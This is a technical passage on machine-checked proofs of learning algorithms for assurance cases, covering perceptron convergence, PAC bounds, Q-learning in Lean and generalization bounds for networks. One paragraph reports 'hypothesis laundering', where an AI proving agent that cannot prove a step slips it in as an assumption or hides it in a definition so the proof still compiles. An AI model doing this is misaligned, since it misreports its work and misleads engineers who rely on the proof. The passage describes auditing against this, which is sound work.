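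Refinement also let them extend the result, with little extra work, to the averaged perceptron, a variant that often does better on new data. It returns an average of all the weights that occurred during training, giving more influence to those that lasted longer. One additional lemma shows that it stops exactly when the basic version does. The lemma does not show that the averaged weights classify the training data correctly, and they may not. In the two-load example, using Freund and Schapire's method of counting how long weights last, (0.6, 0.8) counts once and (−0.2, 0.2) three times. The average is (0, 0.35), which predicts that every load will tip, including the one that stayed put. The lemma therefore cannot be used in an assurance case as evidence of correct classification.

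*Verifying Numerical Methods with Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and Foster, 2025) gives a newer proof, 208 lines long, whose theorem states the limit (R/γ)² explicitly. Isabelle's tools split the proof into 11 obligations and proved 8 of them directly. The difficult part was finding statements that stay true throughout the loop, and these turned out to be the two inequalities of the textbook proof.

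### Running the verified program

Murphy and colleagues used Coq to translate their perceptron into Haskell, an ordinary programming language, and compared the Haskell program with C++ versions on two real data sets, both linearly separable. One contains measurements of 150 iris flowers, and the task is to recognize one species. The other contains 208 sonar readings of 60 numbers each, and the task is to tell metal cylinders, standing in for mines, from rocks.

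| Program | Iris | Sonar |
|---|---|---|
| Coq program, basic translation | 0.049 seconds | 95.4 hours |
| Coq program, optimized translation | 0.027 seconds | 2.14 hours |
| C++ with exact fractions | 0.039 seconds | 6.56 hours |
| C++ with floating-point numbers | 0.021 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Verified check of the floating-point result | 0.027 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

On the sonar data, the optimized Coq program was three times as fast as a C++ program using exact fractions, so its slowness came from exact arithmetic and the number of passes rather than from verification. Training took 4 passes on the iris data and 275,227 on the sonar data. If training started from zero weights, the convergence theorem implies that the sonar data's margin was less than one five-hundredth of the length of the longest input.

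Floating-point arithmetic was far faster, but rounding errors led to weights that misclassified 2 of the 208 training examples in the sonar data. On random separable sets of 50 examples, it typically misclassified about 60% of them. The textbook proof guarantees perfect separation on such data only in exact arithmetic. In 2017, Murphy and colleagues knew of no convergence proof, even on paper, that allowed for rounding. The files accompanying Bryant and colleagues' work now include floating-point variants of verified numerical algorithms, with programs and proofs written by an AI model.

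The optimized translation has a larger trusted base. It replaces Coq's fractions and vectors with Haskell's own, and the proof covers the result only if these behave the same way. In Coq, the function meant to supply fuel supplies none, so the translation also replaces it with Haskell code that supplies an endless amount. This is reasonable, since any amount above E₀ gives the same weights, but Coq did not check the replacement. An assurance case would have to list it among the things people reviewed by hand.

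### Checking the weights instead of the program

The floating-point program was the fastest on both data sets but the only one that gave wrong weights. Murphy and colleagues therefore built a hybrid in which unverified C++ code searches for a separator and a verified checker tests the resulting weights. The checker makes a single pass over the training set in exact arithmetic. It accepts the weights if it finds no mistakes and otherwise returns the misclassified examples. The researchers proved in Coq that any weights the checker accepts classify the whole training set correctly. The checker must reject the floating-point weights for the sonar data, and a team would then have to search again, perhaps with a slower program.

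Whether a set of weights separates the data does not depend on how the weights were found, even if they came from buggy code or a lucky guess. Mathematicians and programmers have used this idea for many other problems. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, explain it with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. If a program gives 6 as the answer for 12 and 18, it can also supply a "witness", two integers that combine the inputs into the answer, such as −1 and 1, because −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. Once a checker has confirmed that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is right, nobody needs to trust the program. A perceptron's weights are themselves the witness, since a checker can test them directly against the data.

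The checker still needs a proof, even if it looks simple. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, includes a program for matching, which means pairing up connected points in a network so that no point is used twice. The program and its description fill 15 pages, while its checker fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to verify the checker, they found that it never tested whether the proposed pairs were connected.

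A verified checker does not guarantee that the unverified program will ever find an acceptable answer. A rejection shows only that these weights fail, and others might succeed. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the approach as weaker than full verification, because it covers only the runs that actually happen, but much easier to apply. It cites a 1,000-line compiler optimization whose proof took 10,000 lines of Coq and more than a year of an expert's time.

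For a model that stays fixed after training, one successful run is enough. In the cart's safety case, an accepted check would support the claim that the installed weights are correct on every training load. The convergence theorem would support the claim that training ends. That claim belongs to the model learning stage and has little to do with safety, because if training never ended, the team would have no model to install. The theorem would matter more for a cart that retrained itself at work and could not operate until it had finished.

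### What the theorem leaves out

A single odd example can make the data inseparable. Suppose a third load has the same width and height as the one that tipped, but did not tip because its contents were heavy at the bottom. The two loads have identical inputs and opposite labels, so no weights can classify both correctly, and the perceptron will never stop making mistakes. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, note that real training data are typically not separable.

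There are limits on mistakes for such data too, but they grow with the number of passes, so they do not guarantee that the loop ends. Freund and Schapire prove a limit of ((R + D)/γ)², where w\* is now any weight vector of length 1 and γ is any positive margin one chooses. D is the square root of the sum of the squared shortfalls, where an example's shortfall is the amount by which it misses that margin. Suppose that R = 1, γ = 0.1, and only one example misses the margin, lying 0.1 on the wrong side of the boundary, so that its shortfall is 0.2. The limit is then 144 mistakes for a single pass, 900 for 100 passes, because the shortfall is counted 100 times, and 44,100 for 10,000 passes. *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (2026) describes the same growth for perceptrons that sort inputs into more than two classes.

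A team that watches a perceptron run for hours cannot tell whether the data are inseparable or just have a small margin. The sonar data would have looked inseparable after 200,000 passes. Developers can limit the number of passes, but if training stops at the limit, the theorem does not apply to the resulting weights. Murphy and colleagues suggest first running a verified test for separability, which they had not built. It would check whether the smallest convex regions around the two classes overlap. Without such a test, teams usually establish that the data are separable by letting training finish, and by then they no longer need the theorem's guarantee that it will.

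The proof does not cover networks with several layers either. It relies on a fixed separator w\* and on every update increasing the weights' component along it. Developers generally train multi-layer networks with backpropagation, which adjusts all layers together and has no comparable guarantee of convergence. Murphy and colleagues expect that parts of their proof would carry over to networks whose inner units are all linear, but such a network can represent only what a single perceptron can, which is much less than the cart's camera software needs.

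The theorem also doesn't cover new data. The rule that a load tips if it is taller than it is wide is correct for both training loads, but it would wrongly classify a wide crate with an engine bolted to one edge as stable. Freund and Schapire have to add the i.i.d. assumption to say anything about future examples. Claim 2 is about the loads that the cart will carry, so a perfect score on the training set is only a small part of the evidence needed to support it. An exception would be a warehouse with, for example, twelve standard loads that always have the same contents and dimensions. If the training set included all twelve with correct labels, the check would cover every load, but a lookup table would then classify them just as well.

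### What counts as "sufficiently developed metatheory"

Murphy and colleagues present their work as a model for verifying other learning algorithms with "sufficiently developed metatheory", but they do not define the phrase. For the perceptron, they already had an exact definition of success, a precise condition on the data and a short proof connecting the two. Checking the proof in Coq made it more trustworthy but did not extend its result.

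Some evidence suggests that the method works for other learning algorithms. In *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, Stewart, Merten and Bagnall (2017) also used refinement to verify an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several actions and learns from their costs. They measured success by regret, the average extra cost compared with always taking the single action that turned out best. They chose this kind of learning partly because "we know when we get it right", whereas in image recognition it is unclear whether "correct" should refer to a test set, the real world or some specified distribution of images. Their development took 7,862 lines, compared with 208 for the perceptron in Isabelle. Bryant and colleagues found that the effort depends mostly on the mathematics behind an algorithm and much less on the length of the program.

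Even a well-developed theory may not establish the property that matters in practice. Bryant and colleagues also verified gradient descent, the basic method for training deep networks. For functions in general, even smooth ones, their theorem guarantees only that the method reaches a point where the slope is nearly zero, and a network at such a point may still perform badly. Other theorems are of limited use because their conditions rarely hold. The perceptron theorem, for example, requires separable data. By contrast, the regret bound of Stewart and colleagues requires only that the costs lie within a known range. The costs can otherwise follow any pattern, even one that an adversary chooses.

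## Other learning algorithms with machine-checked theory

The perceptron's convergence theorem covers only the loads in the training set. Other learning algorithms have theorems about new data or about learning by trial and error, and researchers have checked some of these in Lean.

### Learning a threshold from examples

Suppose every load up to some height t stays on the warehouse cart when it brakes, and every taller load falls off. The developers don't know t, so they brake the cart with n different loads and record which stay on. They want a rule of the form "a load stays on if its height is at most h", which is called a decision stump. The learning algorithm sets h to the height of the tallest load that stayed on, or to 0 if none did.

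Leslie Valiant's definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learnability is the usual way to express that such an algorithm generalizes. A class of rules is PAC learnable if there is a learning algorithm and a function g(ε, δ) such that, given at least g(ε, δ) examples, the algorithm returns a rule with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The examples must be i.i.d., and the basic definition also assumes that some rule in the class labels everything correctly. The guarantee must hold whichever rule that is and for every distribution of examples.

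A Lean proof that decision stumps are PAC learnable comes from Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*. The argument starts from the fact that h is never greater than t, because every load that stayed on was at most t tall. The rule is therefore wrong only about loads taller than h and no taller than t. Now pick a height θ such that a new load's height falls between θ and t with probability exactly ε. If even one training load falls in that range, h is at least θ and the error is at most ε. A single load misses the range with probability 1 − ε, so all n loads miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. (If loads of height t or less are so rare that no such θ exists, the error is below ε anyway.) The developers need

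(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, and therefore n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For an error of at most 1% with probability 99.9%, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.001. The formula gives 687.3, so 688 loads are enough. Halving δ for more confidence adds only 69 loads, but halving ε doubles the total to about 1,380.

The Lean theorem also gives 688. Its formula has an extra −1, but a training vector of size n in the Lean code holds n + 1 examples. The paper's prose version of the theorem keeps the −1 but counts n examples, so it gives only 687. With 687 loads, the probability of a bad rule can be 0.1003%, just over the limit. The error is harmless here, but most readers will use the prose version, which Lean did not check.

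For the cart's safety case, the first step of the proof is more useful than the theorem. Because h never exceeds t, the cart never accepts a load that would fall off, whatever loads the developers tested. This step needs no i.i.d. assumption and took only a tiny part of the work in Lean. The 688 examples limit how often the cart refuses a load it could have carried, which is inefficient but safe. In another application, the same one-sided error could be dangerous. In Tassarotti and colleagues' example, a blood test reading at or below t indicates a disease, so the algorithm's only mistakes are missed patients. Both the first step and the theorem depend on there being a single threshold t.

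### What the formal proof exposed

The argument above wrongly assumes that some range ending at t has probability exactly ε. The same error appears in two standard textbooks, in their proofs of a similar result about rectangles. Suppose half of the loads are 1 metre tall, half are 2 metres tall, and t is 1.5 metres. Any range that ends at 1.5 contains either half of the loads or none, so no such range has a probability of 1%. This case is realistic because warehouses often use boxes of a few standard sizes.

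Tassarotti and colleagues repair the proof by choosing θ as the largest height for which the range from θ to t, including both ends, has probability at least ε. The same range without θ has probability at most ε. Proving these two facts was the hardest part of the formalization, although a third textbook, with the correct definition, describes them as "not hard to see". The theorem itself was true, and the third textbook's errata had already noted the mistake in one of the other two.

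The formal proof also had to include proofs of measurability, nearly all of which the textbooks omit. They make up about a quarter of the Lean development. On the real numbers, probability theory can't consistently assign a probability to every set, only to measurable ones. The claim "with probability 99.9%, the learned rule has an error of at most 1%" is therefore meaningful only if the training samples that lead to such a rule form a measurable set. Measurability also affected the learner's design, because there is no standard choice of measurable sets for functions in general. The Lean version therefore returns the number h instead of a classifier. The required sets are measurable for decision stumps, but some important results in learning theory are false without measurability assumptions. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) later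 presented a way to generate many of the routine proofs automatically.

The verified learner works with exact real numbers, so unlike the Coq perceptron it is not a program that anyone can run.

Some learners have guarantees that do not need the i.i.d. assumption. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) studies a learner that guesses whether each reading lies inside an unknown interval and is told the correct answer after each guess. With 1,000 possible readings, the paper's formula gives 18 as the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee, even if an adversary chooses the readings. A natural strategy is to wait for the first reading inside the interval and then search for each end by repeated halving. When the number of possible readings is below 100,000, an adversary can force this strategy to make one mistake more than the minimum in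 about half of the cases. Daga and Ramu checked their formulas in Lean. Such a bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen.

### Q-learning and its convergence proof

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1989, receives a reward after each action and keeps a table with one number q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward if the system takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After taking action a in state s, receiving the reward r and arriving in state s′, the algorithm updates one entry:

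q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b q(s′, b) − q(s, a)]

The step size α determines how far the entry moves towards the value given by the new evidence. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 20, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, that value is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and the entry rises from 10 to 10.9. This is "tabular" Q-learning; other versions replace the table with a neural network.

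Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved in Lean that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. The theorem has these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.
- While it learns, the system chooses its actions by a fixed policy, meaning that the probability of each action in each state never changes.
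- The resulting sequence of state-action pairs is irreducible, so the system can get from any pair to any other.
- The sequence is aperiodic, so the system does not return to a pair only at multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than 1.
- The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between 2/3 and 1.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also uses the classical conditions on step sizes, which are that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The first condition lets the estimates move as far as necessary from a bad starting point, and the second makes the effect of random noise die out. Both conditions hold for every ν above 1/2 and up to 1. Zhang's range is narrower only because of his proof technique.

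The proof tracks a measure of the distance between the table and the correct values. On average, each step shrinks this distance by a fraction proportional to α and adds noise of order α². The Robbins–Siegmund theorem (1971) then implies that the distance goes to zero. Because successive states depend on each other, Zhang looks at the table only at selected times, spaced so that what happens between two of them is close to the long-run average.

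The same framework covers linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how much reward a fixed policy will earn. It uses a weighted sum of measured features instead of a table, so it can handle many more states. Zhang proves that the weights converge, provided that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The resulting estimates generally only approximate the true values.

Errors in published work were one reason for the project. Zhang lists a 2012 paper on a related algorithm that passed peer review with a major result that was entirely wrong, according to its erratum. Another accepted paper contained a "pseudoproof" of a result that other researchers later proved. A well-known textbook by Vivek Borkar had a major gap that was fixed in the second edition. Experts know of other, undocumented gaps. Zhang also knew of no earlier work in the field that covered all the measurability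 details.

### A gearbox that learns

Van Wesel and Goodloe's *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), written for NASA, includes an automatic gearbox example that shows what such a theorem can contribute to an assurance case. The gearbox controller uses tabular Q-learning to decide whether to shift up, shift down or stay in gear. The state consists of the speed in whole metres per second, the engine's revolutions per minute (RPM) in steps of 500, and the gear. For speeds from 0 to 30 and engine speeds from 1,000 to 6,000, that makes 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states and 5,115 table entries. The controller receives a large reward, divided by the time taken, for reaching 30 metres per second, and a large penalty for actions that would break the gearbox. It usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random to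 keep learning.

| Requirement | What the convergence theorem contributes | What else could support it |
|---|---|---|
| R1: never shift down in first gear | Nothing | Check of the table, or a filter on actions |
| R2: never shift up in fifth gear | Nothing | The same |
| R3: never push the engine above 6,000 RPM | Nothing | Model of the car, and a runtime monitor |
| R4: never let it drop below 1,000 RPM, except in first gear | Nothing | The same |
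| R5: never shift twice in immediate succession | Nothing | Monitor that remembers the last action |
| R6: leave a minimum time between shifts | Nothing | Monitor that counts the steps since the last shift |
| R7: learning converges | A proof, if its assumptions hold | Evidence for the assumptions |
| R8: the rate of convergence has a bound | Nothing | A different theorem |

R1 and R2 are easy to check once learning has stopped. There are 341 states in first gear, and a program can confirm that shifting down does not have the highest entry in any of them. If the controller keeps learning on the road, the program has to repeat the check whenever an entry changes. The check does not cover random exploration. With ε at 3% and three actions to choose from, the controller would try to shift down in 1% of its first-gear decisions. Van Wesel and Goodloe's alternative is a filter that intercepts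 an illegal action and makes the controller choose again. The filter is a few lines of ordinary code, and engineers could prove it correct in the same way as the cart's speed limiter.

R3 and R4 concern the engine, so whether they hold depends on what happens after the controller acts. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest learning a model of the car during training and using it to show, for example, that the probability of exceeding 6,000 RPM is at most 10⁻⁵. They do not specify a time period. If the figure applies to each decision and the controller makes ten decisions a second, it allows about one violation every three hours. The model is also reliable only if training resembled the roads on which people will drive. A monitor could check the RPM directly, but the sensors are accurate only to 5%, so it would have to intervene at a reading of 5,700. The learned table can't distinguish 5,700 from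 nearby readings because it treats everything from 5,500 to 5,999 as the same state.

No policy that uses this table can meet R5 or R6, because the state doesn't include the previous action and the controller can't detect that it has just shifted. A small monitor can record each shift and block the next one. However, if the engine speed climbs quickly towards 6,000 RPM right after a shift, R6 forbids the upshift that R3 requires. Engineers have to decide which requirement takes priority, and should do so before anyone proves the monitor correct.

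The gearbox violates several assumptions of Zhang's theorem, although **R7** looks like a direct match for it. The theorem requires actions to be chosen with fixed probabilities, but the gearbox's policy changes whenever its table does. Pencil-and-paper results cover changing policies, but Zhang expects that formalizing them will require major changes to his framework. The state also does not determine the probabilities of what follows, because speeds are rounded. A car at 20.9 metres per second is in the same state as a car at 20.0 but is more likely to reach 21 next. The main reward depends on elapsed time, which is not part of the state. Irreducibility is the most awkward assumption, because it requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, including downshifts at high RPM that would wreck the gearbox. The developers could instead train in a simulator, where these downshifts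 are harmless and actions can be chosen with fixed probabilities, and then install the finished table in the car.

In an explicit assumption labelled AA1, Van Wesel and Goodloe write that since Q-learning has a convergence guarantee, "it is assumed to converge". They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold in practice and that convergence has no straightforward measure. A drop in reward could mean that learning has gone wrong, or only that the car is adapting to a new situation.

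Requirement **R8** matters most to someone driving the car today. Convergence with probability 1 means that the estimates eventually get as close as one likes to the correct values and stay there, but it gives no bound on how long this takes. In the easiest case, with one state, one action, a constant reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the correct value is 100. If the estimate starts at 0 and ν is 0.7, it takes about 29,500 updates to reach 50 and about 14 million to reach 99. At ten updates a second, that is 49 minutes and 16 days of uninterrupted driving, for a single entry and without noise. The real table has thousands of entries, and each changes only when the car visits it. Inaccurate estimates do not always lead to bad decisions, because only the ranking of the three actions matters, but the theorem gives no bound on the time needed for a correct ranking either.

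Other theorems bound the number of samples that Q-learning needs. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, this number grows faster with the effective horizon (how far ahead rewards still matter) than the number needed by methods that plan with a model. Zhang thinks convergence rates would be straightforward to add to his framework.

The shrinking step size also conflicts with the reason for learning on the road. After a million updates, or 28 hours of driving, the step size is about 0.00006 for ν = 0.7, so the controller would barely react to a worn clutch. If developers keep the step size constant so that the controller can adapt, the theorem no longer applies.

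For a table that stays fixed, developers can check the result instead of the learning process, as with the perceptron's weights. Given a model of the car, a program can compute how much one exact update would change each entry. Each entry's error is at most the largest such change divided by 1 − γ. If the largest change is 0.02 and γ is 0.99, every entry is within 2 of its correct value. This bound depends on the model, but not on how long training took or whether it met Zhang's assumptions.

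### What a machine-checked proof costs

Zhang had never used Lean before and finished the project in three months of part-time work. He used the language models Gemini and ChatGPT to learn Lean, find lemmas in Mathlib, its mathematics library, and prove some small ones. The hardest technical part was conditional expectation, the average of a quantity given what has happened so far. One equation that a mathematician would accept at a glance took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project.

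He also concluded in November 2025 that a language model could not have done the work alone or with little help. Models were good at proving statements that someone had already formalized. He thought they could not yet reliably translate a theorem from English into Lean, or design a framework that others could extend. An AI agent called Gauss had recently formalized a strong version of the prime number theorem, but it relied on an 83-page plan written by humans.

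By June 2026 this assessment was out of date. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manager agent and seven kinds of specialist agent turned textbook statistics into a reusable Lean library. Humans audited the results. In August, *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presented new theorems about learning, along with roughly 4,500 lines of Lean that check the main ones. The formal work also showed that one of the paper's lower bounds holds in a stronger form and that a probability calculation in the written proof was unnecessary.

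Wei and colleagues also describe a new way for a proof to mislead. An agent that can't prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption, and the file still compiles. They call this "hypothesis laundering", or "definition drift" when the agent hides the step inside a definition. An agent asked to prove that the gearbox's learning converges could simply assume that the rounded states behave like a proper Markov chain, and Lean would accept the result. To prevent this, an auditor agent has to match every assumption to a passage in the source text, justify it as a technical need of Lean, or reject it. Unproved assumptions are acceptable when they are disclosed. Li and colleagues, for example, assume several results from other papers and list each one in an appendix.

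The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much less human labour machine-checked proofs now require. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Computing can still be expensive. OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations reportedly took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to the same article. Formalizing a convergence theorem that already has a proof on paper should be a far smaller job. The time needed to check a theorem like Zhang's is no longer a reasonable ground for leaving it out of an assurance case.

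Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, so that effort did not produce it. For the gearbox, engineers still have to decide how much time must pass between shifts. In Tau Ceti, an AI-built library of mathematics described on Lean's website, humans choose what to formalize while AI writes and reviews the code. Assurance engineers would have a similar role, but they would also have to take measurements to show that each assumption is true of a particular car or warehouse, and making proofs easier to produce does not make those measurements easier.

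Human understanding of proofs is also scarce. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich accepted the computer's check of the Riemann proof but, when asked whether he understood it himself, answered "Not yet", according to Texas Public Radio's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). A theorem can be true even if nobody understands its proof, but engineers often need that understanding to work out what happens when an assumption almost holds. Zhang can tell them that the lower limit of 2/3 on ν comes from his method, not from Q-learning itself. A team whose gearbox uses ν = 0.6 therefore has good reason to look for another proof before redesigning the controller. If an AI had produced the theorem and nobody had studied the proof, the team would know only that the theorem did not apply.

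## From training data to unseen data

The theorem about decision stumps covers new loads, but its proof works only for rules with a single threshold. A more general argument requires knowing only the number of different models that training could produce. It also applies to neural networks, but for large ones the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

### Counting the possible models

Take a single model that someone chose before seeing any data, and test it on m i.i.d. examples. Its score is an average of m independent results, each 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The expected value of that average is the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on new examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average can stray. The probability that it exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most exp(−2ε²m). For example, someone who guesses the answers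 to 100 yes-or-no questions scores 60 or more with a probability of at most exp(−2), or 13.5%. (The exact figure is 2.8%.)

A training algorithm picks a model because it does well on the training examples, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it directly. If a thousand people guess their way through the 100 questions, at least one will almost certainly score 60, and an algorithm that picks the best scorer will pick someone lucky. The union bound deals with this problem. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. Let H be the set of models that training could produce and |H| their number. The probability that any model in H has a training accuracy more than ε above its true accuracy is then at most

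|H| · exp(−2ε²m).

If no model in H has such a gap, the trained model doesn't have one either, however the algorithm found it. Setting this expression equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

On a computer, H is finite because the weights occupy a fixed number of bits. B bits can encode at most 2^B models, so ln|H| is at most about 0.69B.

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) proved this bound in Coq as part of a system called MLCert. Their theorem treats training as an unknown function from data to weights, so it covers networks trained with TensorFlow, an unverified library. They applied it to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from 784 pixels, with ten hidden units and ten outputs. With each weight rounded to 2 bits and four 16-bit scaling values added, the network takes up 15,944 bits. A script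 then generated a Coq theorem and proof for that network. The figures below hold with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| | 2-bit weights | 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 15,944 bits | 127,104 bits |
| Accuracy on 240,000 training examples | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| ε from the training examples | 0.152 | 0.429 |
| Guaranteed accuracy from training | 77% | 53% |
| Accuracy on 40,000 held-out examples | 92.6% | 95.7% |
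| ε from the held-out examples | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Guaranteed accuracy from the held-out test | 91% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate but has the weaker guarantee from training data. The held-out test gives a far smaller ε with a sixth of the data, because only one model is being tested and |H| drops out of the formula. For both networks, the training and test accuracies differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so the training bounds overstate the real gap more than a hundredfold.

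Larger networks need far more examples. A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits. For ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 3.9 trillion independent examples. Developers train on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), but neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent. With fewer examples, the bound soon becomes vacuous, meaning that it allows an error of 100%.

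### Why large networks generalize anyway

A network that classifies every training example correctly may still do no better than guessing on unseen data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained Inception, an image network with 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained it without weight decay or altered copies of the images, two common precautions against overfitting. The network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the network with the same settings. It again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would achieve. A larger version of the network fitted 95.2% of a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

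A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples must hold for both CIFAR10 runs. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points, so the bound must also allow a gap of at least 90 points with the correct labels, where the actual gap was 14. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the same experiment to argue against the idea that such networks can in effect produce only a small set of simple models. If they were limited in this way, they would have failed to fit the random labels.

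Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Each training input is given a random label of +1 or −1, and the complexity is how well the best model in the class matches these labels on average, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. For models with outputs between −1 and 1, the gap between training and true averages is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most twice the complexity plus √(2 ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of training inputs. A class of networks that can fit any labels has a complexity close to 1, so this bound is at least as large as the largest possible gap.

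*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) proves the bound in Lean. The work took more than two years and was mostly manual. Unlike MLCert's theorem, this one also covers infinite classes of models. The paper applies it to linear predictors, the kind of model a perceptron learns. If the weight vector and the inputs have length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity for m examples is at most 1/√m, regardless of the number of weights. For 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.01. The paper gives no comparable example for a deep network.

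Other researchers replaced the number of weights with their size, for example with the distance that the weights move during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on five-layer networks that recognize handwritten digits. With ten times as much training data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5. (They behaved better when the networks trained on larger batches of examples.)

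They also proved that the problem extends beyond these bounds to uniform convergence in general. This technique involves showing that training and true accuracy are close for every model in a set at once, as the union bound does. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank the set to the models that gradient descent actually finds. In their examples, even if all of those models have a test error of at most 1%, uniform convergence can't give an error limit below 99%. This happens because a model that is almost always right on new data can be wrong on nearly every point of some other, equally typical training set. The result concerns specific constructions and leaves open whether the technique works for networks trained with weight decay or similar measures.

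### Charging for the description instead of the weights

The union bound divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all models, but an unequal division is just as valid. Before seeing the data, assign each model h a probability P(h), with a total of at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δP(h). Hoeffding's inequality then gives each model its own margin:

ε(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

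If all models have the same probability, this is the earlier formula. A better choice favours models with short descriptions. If a code chosen in advance describes h in L bits, and no description is the beginning of another, we can set P(h) = 2^−L, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes about 0.69L. A network with a billion weights then gets the same margin as any other model if both have 1,000-bit descriptions. PAC-Bayes theory extends the idea to models chosen at random, replacing ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far training has moved the probabilities away from P.

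This approach can distinguish the two CIFAR10 runs. When 50,000 images are randomly labeled with ten classes, a model that reproduces the labels almost always needs a description of about 166,000 bits or more. The margin is then above 1, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on correct labels may have a much shorter description, because the labels follow from features that the images share. The best available explanation for why deep networks generalize is that training on real data tends to produce functions with short descriptions. No theorem guarantees this in advance, and the short description has to be found for each network.

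Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, found descriptions of pretrained language models short enough to give the first non-vacuous bounds for them, covering models with up to nearly a billion weights. These bounds depended on the number of independent documents. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used individual tokens instead. Their method compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, so the tokens need not be independent. It gave non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model in practical use.

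Even with weights rounded to 4 bits, the description grows with the size of the network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to repeat the training. A "student" model generates candidate texts, a "teacher" model picks the ones the student will learn from, and the description records only the picks. A pick takes almost no bits where the two models already agree. For models with 20 training tokens per weight, the descriptions come to about one bit per weight, a quarter of the 4-bit figure, and the part of the bound proportional to description length shrinks by the same factor.

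At equal loss, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones, which fits the observation that larger models generalize better. The guarantee applies to the student, which is an imperfect copy of the teacher.

Different weights can also produce the same behaviour, and counting them separately uses more bits than necessary. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026) therefore counts all versions of a model with the same loss on every input as one. In a toy example with 19,683 possible weight matrices and two number formats, this reduces the number of bits needed from 15.3 to 11.9. The paper also obtains non-vacuous bounds for complete language models.

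Most of these results bound the average loss in predicting the next token of text from the training source, and few assurance cases make claims about that loss. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound a more useful quantity, the error rate of a model that decides whether another model's answers are safe. They start from an existing safety model and describe only the change that further training makes to it. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the same approach to models that learn from automatically checked answers.

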